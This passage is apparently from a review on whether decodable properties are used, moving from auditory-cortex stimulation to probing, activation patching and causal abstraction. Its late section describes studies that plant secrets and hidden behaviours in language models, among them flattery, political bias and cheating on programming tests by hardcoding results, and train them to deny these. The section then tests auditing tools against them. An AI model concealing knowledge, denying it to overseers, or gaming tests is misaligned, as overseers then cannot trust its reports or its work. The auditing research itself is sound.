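Surgeons can pass a weak current through an implanted electrode and ask what the patient notices. In *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex* (2021), Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues compared the effects of this stimulation with what the same parts of the brain encode. They recorded from 636 sites in the left hemispheres of nine patients who listened to sentences and pure tones. Some sites were on the superior temporal gyrus and others were on the temporal plane, which is hidden in the fold above it and includes Heschl's gyrus and the primary auditory cortex.

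The researchers predicted activity at each site from different features of the speech. On Heschl's gyrus and just behind it, the best predictors were the absolute pitch of the voice and detailed patterns of sound frequency over time. On the superior temporal gyrus, they were phonetic features, the sharp rises in loudness that mark syllables, the beginnings of sentences, and pitch relative to the speaker's usual range.

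The division is not absolute. Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021) recorded from Heschl's gyrus in eight patients and found that it encoded phonemes more strongly towards its front and outer end (*Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*). A decoder could therefore find some information about speech sounds in both regions.

Stimulation affected the two regions differently. At 20 sites on the temporal plane, it made patients hear sounds that were not there, such as running water or buzzing. A stronger current made the sound louder, and doubling the rate from 50 to 100 pulses per second made it louder and higher. Patients also listened to single words and repeated them during stimulation, and had no difficulty at any of the 20 sites. At 12 of them, patients reported hearing both the word and the extra sound, with neither distorted.

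Patients could not tell when current was applied to the superior temporal gyrus, and it never made them hear a sound. But at the 14 sites tested with words, the current seriously disrupted their perception of the words. A common report was "I could hear you speaking but can't make out the words." Patients sometimes replaced or dropped speech sounds when they repeated a word, and one said the syllables seemed to have swapped places.

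Hamilton and colleagues also describe a 33-year-old man whose seizures began in his left Heschl's gyrus. Surgeons used the electrodes already in place to destroy that tissue with heat. Afterwards, his hearing tests and understanding of speech were normal.

They conclude that Heschl's gyrus is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceiving speech, and that the superior temporal gyrus probably receives much of its input by another route. Part of the superior temporal gyrus responded to the start of a sentence as early as primary auditory cortex did, which supports the idea of a separate route. If they are right, a decoder could recover phonemes from Heschl's gyrus even though the patient did not need that activity to recognise the word. The recordings would not have revealed this difference in function, because the strength of the high-gamma response did not distinguish sites where stimulation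 produced a sound from sites where it disrupted words.

The evidence that the superior temporal gyrus matters for recognising words is stronger than the evidence that Heschl's gyrus does not. Even if the 20 sites were independent, finding no effect at any of them would be compatible with an effect at up to about 14 percent of such sites, and they are not fully independent because they come from only a few patients. The current may also have added a sound without erasing the activity that the word produced, which would explain why patients heard both. Destroying the tissue avoids this problem, but that evidence comes from one man, and years of seizures may have led other areas to take over the tissue's function. Repeating single clear words is also an easy task, and Heschl's gyrus might matter more in a noisy room.

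The stimulation and the surgery also left Heschl's gyrus in the other hemisphere intact. Hamilton and colleagues reply that the right hemisphere cannot compensate for stimulation of the left superior temporal gyrus, and that primary auditory cortex does not connect directly to the opposite superior temporal gyrus. They acknowledge that information could still travel from the right primary auditory cortex to the right superior temporal gyrus and then to the left one.

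Stimulation is also a crude way to test whether the brain uses a particular property. The current drives a large population of neurons at once and can travel along nerve fibres to other areas. It is closer to removing information than to replacing it, because it does not change an encoded b into a p. The results on the superior temporal gyrus therefore show that word perception depends on this tissue or on areas connected to it, but the substituted speech sounds are only weak evidence that it depends on the phonetic features researchers decode there. To test replacement, researchers would have to make a patient who was listening to "bat" hear "pat" by changing only the activity that encodes voicing.

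### Properties that a network carries without needing them

Researchers can decide in advance which properties will be useful to an artificial network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, such as tense. Tracking a property that never varies does not help a network do its task. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict such properties from the networks' activations, and that this casts doubt on claims that an encoded property affects the original task.

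The experiment estimates how often a property can be decoded from a system whose task did not require it. Brain researchers can rarely obtain this figure. The experiment improves on testing an untrained network, because these networks had learned a real task. A property can still be decodable because the activations preserve much of the input, particularly if the network started from word embeddings that already contained the property.

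Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, took a network that might use a property, removed the property and measured the damage. They worked with BERT, which predicts missing words, and removed information with a series of linear probes. For a property with two values, a linear probe bases its answer on a single direction $w$ in the space of activations. One can delete that direction by replacing $h$ with

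$$h'=h-\frac{w^{\mathsf T}h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The probe now outputs the same label for every word. A newly trained probe may still decode the property from another direction, so the researchers delete that direction too and repeat the process until a new linear probe does no better than guessing. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations.

Deleting many directions would damage a network whatever they encoded. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the effect of each removal with that of deleting an equal number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words much more than random deletion. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made little difference, although probes could decode it. Across the properties they tested, probing accuracy did not predict how much removing a property harmed the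 model.

Deleting everything that a linear probe can find may remove too little, because the information may remain in a nonlinear form that the network can still use. It can also remove too much, because a probe for one property partly relies on others that correlate with it. Kumar and colleagues showed that this kind of removal can destroy features the network needs for its task. When BERT performs worse after losing part-of-speech information, some of the damage may come from lost information about meaning.

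### Editing the board in an Othello network

A replacement experiment is more convincing when the rules of a task determine exactly what should happen after the change. In the board game Othello, players place discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal next moves from written lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

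As mentioned earlier, nonlinear probes recovered the board from this network with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The error rate alone does not show whether the network used a board or the probes computed one from the moves. To test this, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc on it as the opposite colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

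The predictions largely matched the edited board, even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the network uses the decoded board. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal in a pattern that depends on the rest of the board, and random damage would be very unlikely to reproduce that pattern. The researchers had trained the probe only to read the board from the activations, so the effect of the edits on the moves was a separate test of what the probe had found.

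Linear probes had done much worse than nonlinear ones in this study, apparently because the researchers had trained them to decode the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works well if it labels each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. Moving the activations along this probe's directions also changed the moves the network predicted. The network seems to represent the board relative to the player who moves next. The nonlinear probes had decoded the colours correctly, although the network did not use colour to represent the board.

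### Activation patching

For most tasks, researchers have no probe that they trust enough to guide an edit. Activation patching avoids the problem by copying activity from another run of the same network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as the output of a layer.
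2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Let the network finish, and check whether it now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activations are sufficient to change the location that the network gives. But they contain everything the component held about the first sentence, which may include the tower's name, its height and the language spoken around it. To test a more specific property, researchers can copy only part of the activations. If they think that one direction $v$, of length 1, encodes the property, they change the second run's activations $h_B$ to

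$$h_B'=h_B+\left(v^{\mathsf T}h_A-v^{\mathsf T}h_B\right)v.$$

This gives the second run the first run's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

The researcher still has to find $v$. A popular method, distributed alignment search, learns it by gradient descent, trying many patches and adjusting the direction until the network's answers change as the researcher wants. Unlike the Othello probe, this search is trained on the desired output. A successful patch is therefore weaker evidence, because the search may only have found some way to steer the network to that output.

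### Changing the output through a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues show how such a search can go wrong with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. The network simply repeats its input. Given $x$, its hidden units take the values $(x,0,x)$, and its output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were not.

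Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in a run on 7 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and are equal in the second. The patch spreads this difference equally over both units, so the hidden values change from $(3,0,3)$ to $(5,2,3)$. The output is $2\times2+3=7$, the same as if the researcher had replaced the value in the third unit.

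A probe on the first unit would decode the input perfectly, and a patch along the direction that combines the first two units changes the output exactly as intended. Yet the network normally uses neither unit to produce its output. The patch works because the first unit correlates with the input and the second has a dormant connection to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language network. They used sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Earlier researchers had found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that components in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. A block of units in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes very little.

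The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in the layer 8 block and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to make the network predict the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of more than 100 percent means that the network, on average, scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

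| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 block | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

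Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. A direction that carried the signal would have kept most of its effect. Such disconnected parts are easy to find by accident because the block has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

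The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method altogether. They recommend further tests of whether a patch acts through the network's normal route. They also use dormant routes to explain why other researchers could change a fact by altering a layer's weights whether or not the layer seemed to store that fact. An edit can apparently create a new route to the answer, so a successful edit does not show where the network stored the original fact.

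Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the results in GPT-2 partly to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that describing the small network's hidden layer with different axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, and splits the third unit into a disconnected part and a dormant part.

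The objection works against the toy example but less well against the result in GPT-2. There, changing the axes in the same way would mean mixing the units of one block with the residual stream, which is a separate part of the network. The objection also doesn't affect the independent evidence that this block contributes little. The block may still carry a weak version of the signal, because 13.5 percent of the preference disappeared even without the disconnected part.

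### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

The small network shows how a badly chosen direction can mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a flexible enough search makes patching almost meaningless, just as a flexible enough probe can compute a property that the network never computed.

They examine causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their algorithms takes four items, checks whether the first two are the same and whether the last two are the same, and answers yes if the two checks agree. If a network works this way, it should be possible to find the result of the first check in its activations, replace it with the result from another input, and get the answer the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

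The result may not have units of its own, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map $\phi$. The map must be reversible. They apply it to the activations, replace the part that they assign to the first check, and transform everything back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{replace}(\phi(h))\bigr).$$

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network gives the algorithm's answer after such a replacement in new test cases. Most researchers allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

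Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as written texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
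- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from them and compute what the algorithm would do. If every output can be produced by some activations, the map can then select ones that produce the required answer, so the algorithm is in effect inside the map. The second assumption is realistic for language networks, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that it almost always holds for a transformer's final state.

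The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem.

The first experiments used a small network trained on the four-item task. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two checks separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80 percent on a network with random weights, where guessing gives 50 percent. But for an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

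They then tested Pythia, a family of language networks, on choosing between two names. The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two larger networks, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with networks of every size before any training. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network with random weights cannot have been following the algorithm, so the maps must have supplied what the network lacked.

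Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-weight network, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the network's own performance. The simpler nonlinear maps also succeeded only once the network was partly trained. So some alignments are much easier to find in a network that has learned the task.

This is the reason to keep using linear maps, but it does not show that networks encode everything linearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network uses, but if they allow any map, they will find variables that are not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They offer no general solution and point out that research on probes never settled the same question. Some of the same precautions can still help, such as reporting how accuracy changes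 with the complexity of the map, repeating the search on an untrained network, and using control tasks, which Arora and colleagues had already applied to this kind of search in 2024.

### Patching inside a brain-to-speech decoder

In 2026, researchers began to apply activation patching to networks that decode speech from intracranial recordings. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) used data from *VocalMind* (2025), a public dataset with just over an hour of depth recordings. It includes the trials described earlier, in which one person spoke, mouthed and imagined the same 100 Mandarin sentences, with two repetitions of each. The experiments therefore concern produced or imagined speech, but the method would work the same way for heard speech.

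The decoder has three stages. A convolutional layer extracts short patterns from the recording into 64 channels, a recurrent network combines these over time, and a linear layer turns the result into a spectrogram. Maghsoudi and Mishra ran the decoder on a recording of an imagined sentence and replaced the activations of the convolutional or recurrent stage with those from the spoken version of the same sentence. They then measured how well the resulting spectrogram correlated with the true one.

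| Recording given to the decoder | Source of the patched activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | None | 0.752 |
| Imagined | None | 0.725 |
| Mouthed | None | 0.569 |
| Imagined | Spoken | 0.954 |
| Mouthed | Spoken | 0.954 |
| Imagined | Mouthed | 0.534 |
| Spoken | Imagined | 0.177 |

Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that the decoder's internal activations determine the quality of the speech, whatever the recording. They attribute the gap between spoken and imagined speech mainly to how the decoder organises information, and not to the quality of the signals. The patching results do not support this. If $z_V$ is the complete set of activations from the spoken trial and $f_{\text{post}}$ is the rest of the decoder, they give the patched output as

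$$\tilde y=f_{\text{post}}(z_V).$$

The imagined recording does not appear in this formula, so replacing a whole layer has the same effect as giving the decoder the spoken recording. This is why patching imagined and mouthed trials produced exactly the same score. The patch replaced imagined speech with spoken speech and did not improve the decoding of imagined speech.

By the same formula, patching in the spoken activations should give the decoder's ordinary score for spoken speech, but it gave 0.954 instead of 0.752. Maghsoudi and Mishra do not explain the difference. They may have calculated the patched scores on trials used to train the decoder, or with a different trained decoder.

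They also blended the activations of two conditions in different proportions. The output quality changed smoothly, which they take as evidence that the three kinds of speech lie on a continuum inside the decoder. For the recurrent stage, though, a gradual change in the output follows from the decoder's design. Only a linear layer comes after that stage, so blending the activations of any two recordings in equal parts gives the average of their spectrograms, even if the recordings have nothing in common.

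A further test kept 16 of the 64 convolutional channels from the matching spoken trial and filled the rest from a random spoken trial. The correlation was 0.666 when the 16 channels were those that had mattered most in earlier tests, and 0.564 when they were a random block. This is reasonable evidence that the channels picked out by the earlier tests carry more of the information about the sentence. But the imagined recording again contributed nothing to the output, because every channel came from speech spoken aloud.

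The donor activations do contain information about the target. Maghsoudi and colleagues compared the three conditions using the same dataset and took the audio of the spoken sentence as the target for all three. The donor activations come from the brain of someone saying that sentence and hearing their own voice, possibly in the same trial that provided the target. If sound leaked into the cables, the activations could also contain a trace of the target audio itself.

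The same comparison shows that the decoder recovers little from imagined speech alone. A decoder of this design scored 0.59 at matching spoken trials to the right sentence and 0.07 at matching imagined ones, where zero is chance. The correlation of 0.725 for unpatched imagined speech therefore probably reflects features that most sentences share, such as when speech starts and stops. Activations from a spoken trial could easily add the missing information about the sentence.

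Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) avoid some of these problems in a follow-up on the same participant, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*. They replaced only some of the units in a layer, so the rest of the activity still came from the imagined or mouthed recording. They also trained a separate decoder for each condition and patched only held-out trials. Replacing a single unit changed the correlation by about 0.0001 on average. Replacing a small group of the most effective units improved decoding of mouthed and imagined speech, but adding more eventually made it worse. Spoken trials were the most useful source, and no source improved decoding of speech spoken aloud.

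They then checked whether the same units helped when the donor activations came from different conditions. The most effective units for two sources overlapped about five to eight times as much as expected by chance in the recurrent stage, but no more than chance in the convolutional stage. They suggest that a decoder for imagined speech could reuse the later stage of one trained on spoken speech, so patients would have to provide less imagined speech.

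That idea is useful for building a device, but some of the gains may be inflated. The researchers seem to have used the same trials to rank the units and to measure the groups' effect, which favours units that did well by luck. They also do not say whether they kept both repetitions of a sentence in the same part of the data. If not, the decoder had already trained on many of the test sentences.

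Both studies intervene only on the decoder, so nothing in the experiments alters the patient's brain or what the patient says, hears or imagines. In these studies, a group of decoder units is causal if changing those units changes the decoder's output. Overlapping units in the recurrent stage could reflect a code the brain uses for both speaking and imagining speech, or how the decoder learned to produce spectrograms of Mandarin.

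A donor trial from a different sentence would help show what the patches contribute. If spoken activations from sentence B made the decoding of imagined sentence A more accurate, the patches would probably be supplying something general, such as a stronger signal or better timing. If the output moved towards sentence B, the patches would be supplying the words.

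## Testing decoders where the right answer is known

If a decoder recovers voicing from a patient's auditory cortex, researchers can compare the result with other recordings or with the effects of stimulation, but not with a complete account of how the cortex works, because none exists. For some artificial systems, researchers have at least a partial account, because people designed the system or trained it to have a particular property. Researchers can test their methods on these systems and count how often they detect a property that is there and how often they detect one that isn't.

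### Three checks for faithful decoding

Decoding is faithful if the decoder's output matches what the system itself encodes and uses. A test of faithfulness should check that the decoder recovers the right property and not a confound, preserves how the system relates the property's values to one another, and reproduces the system's errors.

A decoder can be accurate without showing how the values it decodes are related in the network. Suppose a network adds hours on a twelve-hour clock and stores each hour $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{12},\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{12})$. A linear probe with one output per hour can identify every hour correctly. But the probe's labels are twelve unrelated categories, so its accuracy does not show that the network places 11 next to 0. A researcher who assumed the hours lay along a line would wrongly put 11 and 0 at opposite ends.

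A decoder can also be accurate without sharing the system's errors. Suppose a patient hears 1,000 syllables, half "ba" and half "pa", and mishears 100 of them. Two decoders give these results:

| | Matches the sound when the patient is right (900 trials) | Matches the sound when the patient is wrong (100 trials) | Agreement with the sound | Agreement with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder A | 860 | 90 | 95% | 87% |
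| Decoder B | 855 | 5 | 86% | 95% |

Researchers who score decoders against the audio would choose A, although B is the better guide to what the patient heard. To measure this, let $c$ be the share of trials on which decoder and patient are both right or both wrong, and $c_0$ the share one would expect if their errors were independent. The agreement beyond chance is then

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

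The value is 0.07 for A and 0.76 for B. The earlier speech decoder built from pretrained generators may also have failed this check, since it did not seem to confuse s with z as people do.

Even so, B may not be more faithful to the recorded tissue. If the patient's errors arise at a later stage, the tissue may have encoded the sound correctly, and A would then be the faithful decoder. To tell which decoder is faithful, we need to know, independently of both, what the tissue encodes.

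### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know what each part of the chip does, and a simulator reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

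They first disabled each transistor in turn. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and affected one or two games for the other 385. Those 385 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that some games require and others don't. The usual logic of a lesion study would nevertheless classify a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs as a Donkey Kong transistor. Disabling a part correctly shows that it is necessary for a behaviour, but doesn't show what the part does.

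Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly related to brightness. The five shown in the paper are not directly involved in setting it, but a decoder trained on them could probably have predicted it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the relation comes from differences between stages of the game.

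They then averaged the switching within five regions of the chip, to imitate local field potentials, and used Granger causality to test whether the past of one region's signal helped to predict another's. The test correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

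In their last analysis, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals and compared them with 25 known signals. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They consider this a poor result because it does little to explain how the chip processes information.

That standard is demanding. The chip uses its clock and its read-write signal, so the analysis found something real under the working definition of representation. But someone without the chip's design could not have distinguished this finding from the misleading one about brightness.

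The study gives examples of success and failure but does not measure how often each occurs, and it did not train decoders and test them on held-out data. Chips also differ from brains in ways that matter for these methods. Nearly half of the transistors were individually essential to all three games, whereas a brain rarely depends on one neuron. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing the methods on artificial networks instead, because they roughly resemble brains and researchers can observe and manipulate them completely.

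### Networks built around a known algorithm

Researchers can write a short program and translate it directly into a network's weights, so that they know which activations hold each intermediate result. They can also train a small network on a task with a simple solution, such as modular arithmetic (which includes adding hours on a clock) or the addition of whole numbers, both of which Barez and colleagues mention. Training specifies only the correct outputs, and a network could add hours by memorising a table or by rotating around a circle. Researchers therefore have to work out the trained network's algorithm by other means, and a decoder test based on their findings can be no more reliable than that analysis.

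With a hand-built network there is no such doubt. Suppose the clock network adds two hours $a$ and $b$ with the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, for example

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two hours. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a linear probe to tell hours 0 to 5 from hours 6 to 11. The probe is perfectly accurate, even on new recordings with a little noise, because a straight line through the circle separates the two groups. But the network never divides the hours in this way.

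The same is true of any unbroken run of hours. A line can split twelve points on a circle into two groups in 66 ways, so a linear probe could decode 66 properties that the algorithm doesn't use. It could not decode whether the hour is odd or even, because odd and even hours alternate around the circle. Linear probes here find only properties that fit the arrangement of the hours on the circle, but they cannot pick out the two coordinates that the network multiplies.

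This example also shows that a false discovery rate from a toy network means little by itself, because it depends on which properties are tested. The rate would be very high for a researcher who tested all 66 divisions and zero for one who tested only the coordinates. To make the rate informative, the tested properties have to resemble those that researchers would propose in practice.

Untrained networks provide known negatives on a larger scale, because they cannot have learned an algorithm. Flexible alignment maps gave a false positive when Sutter and colleagues used them to match an algorithm for choosing names to language networks with random weights.

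### Networks that hold a secret

A third kind of test starts from a large language network and adds something for researchers to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained networks to act on a piece of information but deny having it. One network's outputs hint at a secret word, such as "gold", but never include it. Another answers as if the user were a woman or, in a second version, a man. A third follows an instruction, written in a simple code, that it was trained not to reveal.

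The researchers checked that the networks used their secrets. The gender network, for example, had to choose between answers that were each right for only one gender, and it did about as well as an ordinary network that had been told the user's gender. Good performance in these checks shows from a network's behaviour that it uses its secret, before anyone examines its activations.

A smaller language network, the auditor, then had to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one tool. Some tools read activations. The logit lens takes the activations at a middle layer and treats them as if they came from the last one:

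$$p_k=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_k)\bigr),$$

where $U$ is the matrix that the network uses to choose its next token and $\mathrm{norm}$ is its final rescaling step. This is a linear probe that needs no training, so it cannot memorise labels. In an earlier network of the same type, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that the probability of the secret word "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, though the network never wrote the word. Sparse autoencoders, another tool, rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, each with a description in words.

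Both tools helped the auditor in most tests. Cywiński and colleagues also applied them to the original network, before it learned the secret. There the tools gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original network could already partly decode. This control makes it unlikely that the auditor's success came from its prior expectations or from the wording of the conversation.

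But methods that needed no activations did better. The most effective was to write the start of the network's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the network continue. On questions that asked for the secret directly, such methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for gender and the coded instruction. Tools that read activations did worse on these questions partly because a network can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret. A decoder that finds nothing then may be correct about the activations, even though the network's weights still contain the information.

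How researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the secret-word and gender networks were trained without unrelated conversations, and their activations were biased towards the secret whatever the topic. Cywiński and colleagues say this made tools for reading activations "unrealistically effective" on the secret word. They corrected it by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

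In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 networks and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used a milder or a stronger method to train the network not to confess. An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each network and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could chat with the network in every run, and in most runs it also had one other tool.

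| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which one of ten guesses was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically generated texts for the network to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically generated conversations in which the network writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many automatically generated openings for the network's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
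| Changing activations to make the network more honest | 22.3% |

None of the top three tools uses activations. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on networks trained with documents and the milder concealment method. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, so a researcher who tested only the easier networks would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether these tools help.

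Sometimes the tools found the right evidence, but the investigator did not use it well. One network had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the evidence was false because networks altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time following up these reports.

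The scoring does not measure such false discoveries, because a run can include nine wrong guesses without penalty. If each successful run contained exactly one right guess, only about 6 of every 100 guesses made with the best tool would be right. That figure is too harsh, since the investigator had to make ten guesses regardless of its confidence in them, and some guesses counted as wrong may correctly describe other quirks of the original network. A fairer measure would let the investigator give one answer or none and would include networks with no planted behaviour.

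These results suggest that secrets a network demonstrably uses often leave traces in its activations, but that researchers commonly fail to find them even when they can read every unit. The planted behaviours also come from narrow extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than behaviours that develop during ordinary training.

### Recording a speech network through simulated electrodes

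None of these tests imitates the main difficulty of intracranial recording, which is that there are only a few contacts and each combines the activity of many neurons. Researchers could reproduce this difficulty in an artificial speech recogniser that they otherwise understand. They would play it speech, record its activity only through simulated electrodes, and see what they would conclude from an ordinary decoding study.

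Earlier papers contain parts of this experiment. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019) recommends testing analysis methods on simulated field potentials, for which the activity of every neuron is known, and lists earlier uses of simulation, such as testing software that sorts electrical spikes by neuron. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) comes closer, describing fMRI voxels simulated from an image-recognition network. Each voxel averaged the activity of nearby units, with noise added, and each simulated participant had a different random set of voxels. The aim was to test statistics for comparing the distances between activity patterns, not to test a speech decoder or check its findings with interventions.

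The full experiment for speech is therefore a proposal. It would go like this:

1. Choose a speech recogniser and a list of properties, such as voicing, pitch and part of speech. Use interventions to find out which ones the network relies on. If it uses voicing, for example, editing voicing in its activations should change its transcript from "bat" to "pat".
2. Arrange the units of each layer on an imaginary sheet and place 50 to 150 electrodes on it.
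3. Play 20 minutes of speech and train the usual decoders on the simulated recordings, with separate blocks for training and testing.
4. Train the same decoders on all the units without noise.
5. Compare both sets of results with the interventions.

The signal at electrode $e$ could be

$$y_e(t)=\sum_i w_{ei}\,h_i(t)+\varepsilon_e(t),$$

where $h_i(t)$ is the activation of unit $i$, the weight $w_{ei}$ shrinks with the unit's distance from the electrode, and $\varepsilon_e(t)$ is noise that neighbouring electrodes partly share. A more realistic version would first turn the activations into something like firing rates, which cannot be negative.

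Choosing how to arrange the units is harder, because most units in a network have no natural position on a sheet. In cortex, neurons with similar preferences often sit together, but this is not true for every property. The researchers would have to try several arrangements, from completely mixed to strongly clustered, and report how the results changed.

Here is an invented result for 40 properties that the network carries, of which it uses half.

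| | Used by the network | Carried but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded through the electrodes | 14 | 12 |
| Not decoded | 6 | 8 |

The decoder succeeds for 70 percent of the used properties and 60 percent of the unused ones, so the likelihood ratio, which nobody can calculate for a real brain region, is only 1.17. If one takes decoding as evidence of use, 12 of the decoder's 26 discoveries, or 46 percent, are false.

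Better recordings would not necessarily make decoding a better guide to which properties the network uses. Probes on all the units might decode all 40 properties, which would not distinguish the ones the network used from the rest. Blurred recordings could even be more informative about use, if the network expresses the properties it uses more strongly than the others. The experiment would test whether that happens. It would also show why a decoder misses a property. If the decoder succeeds on all the units but fails on the electrodes, the failure is due to the electrodes.

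### What coarse recordings miss

The macaque study mentioned earlier, *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015), made a similar comparison in living brains. The monkeys saw pictures of five men, each from five angles, and brain scans missed a code for face identity that single neurons carried. According to Neuroskeptic's blog post *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, four monkeys had electrodes and five had scans, but only one had both.

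The scans did reveal the angle of the face in every patch, consistent with the neurons' activity. In patch AL, the neurons encoded both identity and angle, but the scans revealed only the angle.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to sit together, while those that prefer the same face are more scattered. Suppose a sensor averages $n$ neurons, and each responds more strongly to one of two faces by an amount $s$. If all of them prefer the same face, the average also differs by $s$. If their preferences are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical difference is

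$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

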